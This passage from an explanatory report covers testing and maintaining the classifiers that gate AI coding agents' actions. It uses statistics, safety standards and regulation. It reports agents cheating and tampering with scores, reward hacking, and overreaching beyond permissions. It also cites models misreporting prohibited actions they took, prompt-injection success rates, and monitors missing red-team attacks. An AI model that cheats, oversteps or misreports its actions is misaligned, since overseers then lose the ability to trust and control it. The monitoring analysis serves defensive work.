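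That is an illustration rather than a forecast, because many of the cheats, such as tampering with a score, would not be requests to a permission gate, and the company's own work may offer fewer chances to cheat. The low rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

Other tests produce different ranges. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11 per cent probability of cheating, the next best model 39 per cent and Grok 78 per cent. On the UK institute's cybersecurity tasks, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. Opus 5.5 did well and Grok badly on both of the broader tests, so the order of the models may be more dependable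 than any one rate, though neither the order nor the rates can replace a measurement on the company's own work.

The UK institute found no clear link between an agent's capability and cheating, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them. Models from the same supplier can also differ widely. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Upgrading from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reduced the demand rate, but a later upgrade might not.

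A new agent can also change the mix of dangers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time against two of Google's Gemini 4 models, compared with 64.7 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs. A company that switched to one of them might see few successful attacks but frequent overreach, and its classifier might be worse at recognising overreach than attacks. In that case *m* would rise along with *D*.

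An agent can behave differently under new instructions. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* (2025) found that this behavior varied greatly with prompt wording, though it used only four scenarios and older models. A company that rewrites its agents' standing instructions should therefore re-examine the classifier as it would for new agents.

Before switching agents, the company could run the old and new ones on the same sample of past tasks in a sandbox and have people count the dangerous attempts. The old agent makes one such attempt per 10,000 actions, so it would make about ten in a trial of 100,000. If the new agent made hundreds, the difference would be obvious. A rise from ten to fifteen could easily be chance, so a trial this small would reliably detect only a large increase.

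### What auto mode's improved average conceals

Anthropic's hardening of auto mode after outside attacks is a rare published example of testing before and after a change. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) presents the campaign as a pilot for a method of attacking monitors. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. The table applies those changes to 100 withheld attacks, assuming the old version missed 12.

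| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Old version missed | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The total falls from twelve misses to eight, but two of the eight are new. Anyone who relied on the classifier to stop those two kinds of attack is worse off, which the lower total does not show.

Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how much harm each attack would cause if missed. In the invented company's figures, a missed attack causes lasting harm 5 per cent of the time if the danger is minor and 50 per cent of the time if it is serious. If the six newly caught attacks were minor and the two new misses serious, the update would on average prevent 0.3 lasting harms and cause one. Anthropic does not report which attacks the new version missed, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for auto mode.

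It also depends on how good the old version was. If an update catches half of the old misses and loses 2 per cent of the old catches, the new miss rate is

0.5 × *m* + 0.02 × (1 − *m*),

which is lower than *m* only if *m* was above about 4 per cent. On a mix of dangers of which the old version missed just 2 per cent, the same update would raise the miss rate to about 3 per cent. The loss would probably be smaller on easy cases than on attacks that people had designed to be hard, but a team would have to test that on its own mix.

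Some of the misses that appear after an update may have nothing to do with it. A language model can give different verdicts on the same input, so testers should run the old version twice on the same inputs and count how many verdicts change. If 2 per cent of its catches turn into misses on the second run, a similar percentage after the update probably doesn't indicate a new weakness.

The number of attacks also matters. With 100 attacks, the new version might catch six that the old one missed and miss two that the old one caught. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time. With 1,000 attacks and a split of 60 to 18, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

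#### Why a withheld test wears out

Each time developers act on the result of a withheld test, the test loses some of its value, even if they never see the attacks in it. Suppose ten versions of a classifier each miss 7 per cent of attacks, and a team tests them all on the same 200 withheld attacks and keeps the one that misses the fewest. If the versions' errors vary independently, the chosen version will appear to miss only about 4 per cent.

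A pass mark has the same weakness. If the limit is a miss rate of 1 per cent, a classifier that catches all 299 dangerous actions in a test passes at 95 per cent confidence. A version exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if a team may submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent. Testers can correct for this if they fix the number of attempts beforehand. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent over ten attempts, they need to require each version to catch 528 dangerous actions without a miss.

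Using fresh attacks for each release decision is safer. Once the developers have seen an attack, testers can add it to a regression set and run that set on every later version to check that old weaknesses have not returned. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This helps, but testers who use a hosted model still have to send the items to the supplier's servers.

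### Modification under IEC 61508, and proof tests

Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, engineers may change safety software only after someone has authorised a request that sets out the change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect. They then do an impact analysis to decide whether the hazards need a new assessment and how far back in the development process they must go. They repeat every step from that point on. The standard highly recommends rechecking the changed module at every safety integrity level (SIL), and rechecking every module the change affects from SIL 2 upwards.

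Impact analysis saves work in a conventional program, because a change to the alarm display need not affect the code that closes the valve. It saves much less after a developer retrains a classifier, because a careful analyst would have to assume that retraining affected how the classifier handles every kind of danger.

Changes to a prompt are a harder case. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition has an annex on systems that engineers configure with data, from fixed functions with simple settings to open functions that users program. A list of trusted servers resembles a simple setting, but an English instruction about what counts as consent can alter almost any verdict, so changing it deserves the same scrutiny as changing a program.

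Proof tests, such as operating a shutdown valve at fixed intervals, deal with faults that develop between modifications. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate *λ* and the engineers test every *T* hours, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average, and the probability of failure on demand is about

PFD ≈ *λT* / 2.

For a valve that sticks once in 50 years, yearly tests give a PFD of 0.01 and monthly tests a PFD of about 0.0008.

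A frozen classifier does not wear out, but an unannounced change to the model, the agent or the work can raise its miss rate, and the rise may go unnoticed until the next test. If the miss rate rises by Δ*m* at an unpredictable moment, the classifier will make on average about *D* × Δ*m* × *T* / 2 extra misses before the next test, where *D* is the number of demands per day and *T* is the number of days between tests. With 100 demands a day and a rise from 1 to 5 per cent, testing every 90 days would allow about 180 extra misses, and testing daily would allow about two.

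### A proof test for a classifier

The closest equivalent to operating the valve is to send the classifier dangerous actions whose correct verdict the testers already know. The software must ensure that these seeded actions never run on a live system, whatever the verdict. Most can go to the classifier alone, but some should go through the whole gate in a disposable environment, to check that the gate still withholds the commands the classifier blocks.

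Running the same small test set every day is a good way to detect changes, because an unchanged model should give almost the same answers. The team should also run a new set each day to sample dangers that the fixed set omits. Suppose the new set contains 300 actions, the classifier normally misses 1 per cent of them, and nine or more misses trigger an alarm. False alarms would then occur about once every nine months. If the miss rate rose to 5 per cent, the alarm would have about a 96 per cent chance of sounding on the first day. If the rate only doubled to 2 per cent, detection would take about a week on average.

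This test can show that a classifier has become worse, but it is far too small to show that the classifier meets a limit as strict as one in 10,000.

#### Drift alarms and samples of approvals

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors Auto-review in use by tracking how often agents ask for review, how often the reviewer approves or rejects, how long it takes, how often users overrule it and which commands it frequently flags. These figures are easy to collect and help identify friction, but they don't measure how often the reviewer approves actions it should have stopped.

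A fall in the number of blocks is a particularly poor sign of a rising miss rate, because nearly all of the invented company's blocks would be false alarms. If the miss rate doubled from 17 to 34 per cent, there would be 17 fewer blocks a day, but the daily total varies by about 64 through chance. Watching what reaches the classifier would be more useful. A tool that nobody used last month, or a new destination for uploads, suggests that the work no longer resembles the test cases.

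Reviewers should also examine a random sample of approved actions, because even a small sample might reveal a kind of danger that the seeded tests left out. They need records of what happened, not just the agent's account. When the UK institute asked models about prohibited actions they had taken, the models described the actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

#### Incidents and the suspension of authority

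An incident review should establish which term of the harm rate the company estimated wrongly. If a backup restored a deleted table, the review should still count the miss, because the classifier allowed a dangerous action even though no lasting harm occurred. Reviewers can then test the classifier on variants of the action that use other wording and other tools, to find out whether the miss was isolated. They then add the variants to the regression set.

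The invented company also needs rules for when to take decisions away from the classifier. Auto mode and Auto-review limit repeated denials, which restrains an agent that keeps trying but does nothing about a classifier that approves too much. For serious dangers, the company allows 0.002 misses a day, or one in 500 days. A classifier that met this limit would have about a one in 580 chance of two or more misses in a given 30 days. A sensible rule would therefore be to start a review after the first serious miss and suspend the classifier's authority over such actions after a second within 30 days.

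The company has to decide beforehand what happens when it suspends the classifier's authority over a kind of action. Its staff can handle only 100 interruptions a day, so they could not make a million decisions themselves. They could decide on the few actions of that kind that concern live databases, while fixed rules blocked the rest and the classifier continued to judge routine work. Someone other than the people who need the agents' output should decide when to restore the classifier's authority, and only after a new miss test.

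### Approving updates in advance

If every change required a complete new assessment, a supplier might put off repairs that users need. Medical regulators have faced this problem with software that learns from data. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without submitting a new application for each one.

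In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer for a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer therefore fixes the test methods and pass marks before anyone knows how the new version performs. A change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests, does not get this exemption.

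The EU's AI Act has a similar effect. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the supplier did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act expressly exempts changes that the supplier determined in advance and documented. Planned updates to a frozen model also seem to fall outside the definition.

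The FDA's arrangement is stronger for a permission gate because the regulator examines the plan. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a gate for critical infrastructure carries out its own assessment, so it could write a lenient plan and approve it. Neither scheme covers an ordinary coding agent's gate, but a company could ask its supplier for a similar plan. The plan might allow new blocking rules after a regression test and a fresh miss test, and require a full assessment for a new underlying model or for access to live systems.

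If a plan allows each update to be half a percentage point worse than the one before it, the tenth may be five points worse than the version the assessor approved. Testers should therefore compare every update with the approved version as well as with its predecessor. They should also set a separate limit on new misses for each level of harm and budget for new attacks on every update.

### When the supplier can change the model

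These procedures start only if someone knows that something has changed. With a hosted classifier, the supplier can replace the model, edit the prompt or adjust a detector while the customer's software stays the same. The outside testers who attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in July 2026 recorded the versions as Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. Those numbers identify the programs on the user's computer but do not necessarily identify everything on the supplier's servers, where Anthropic's detector for prompt injections runs.

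A customer can ask for every verdict to carry a version identifier covering the model, prompt and threshold, and for notice before any of these changes. If the contract doesn't provide this, the fixed set of seeded actions is the best protection. If several verdicts on the set change overnight, the customer should assume it has a new classifier and suspend the classifier's authority over serious actions until the miss tests are complete. Unchanged verdicts are less conclusive, because an update may affect only kinds of action that the set does not contain.

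Freezing the version has a drawback, since a customer who had stayed with the old auto mode would have kept missing attacks that the hardened one caught. If the supplier runs both versions for a short time, the customer can test the new one before switching. The customer could also require both to approve each action in the meantime. In the example of 100 withheld attacks, only the six that both versions missed would get through, compared with twelve for the old version and eight for the new. However, every action would need a second check, and a false alarm from either version would block an action.
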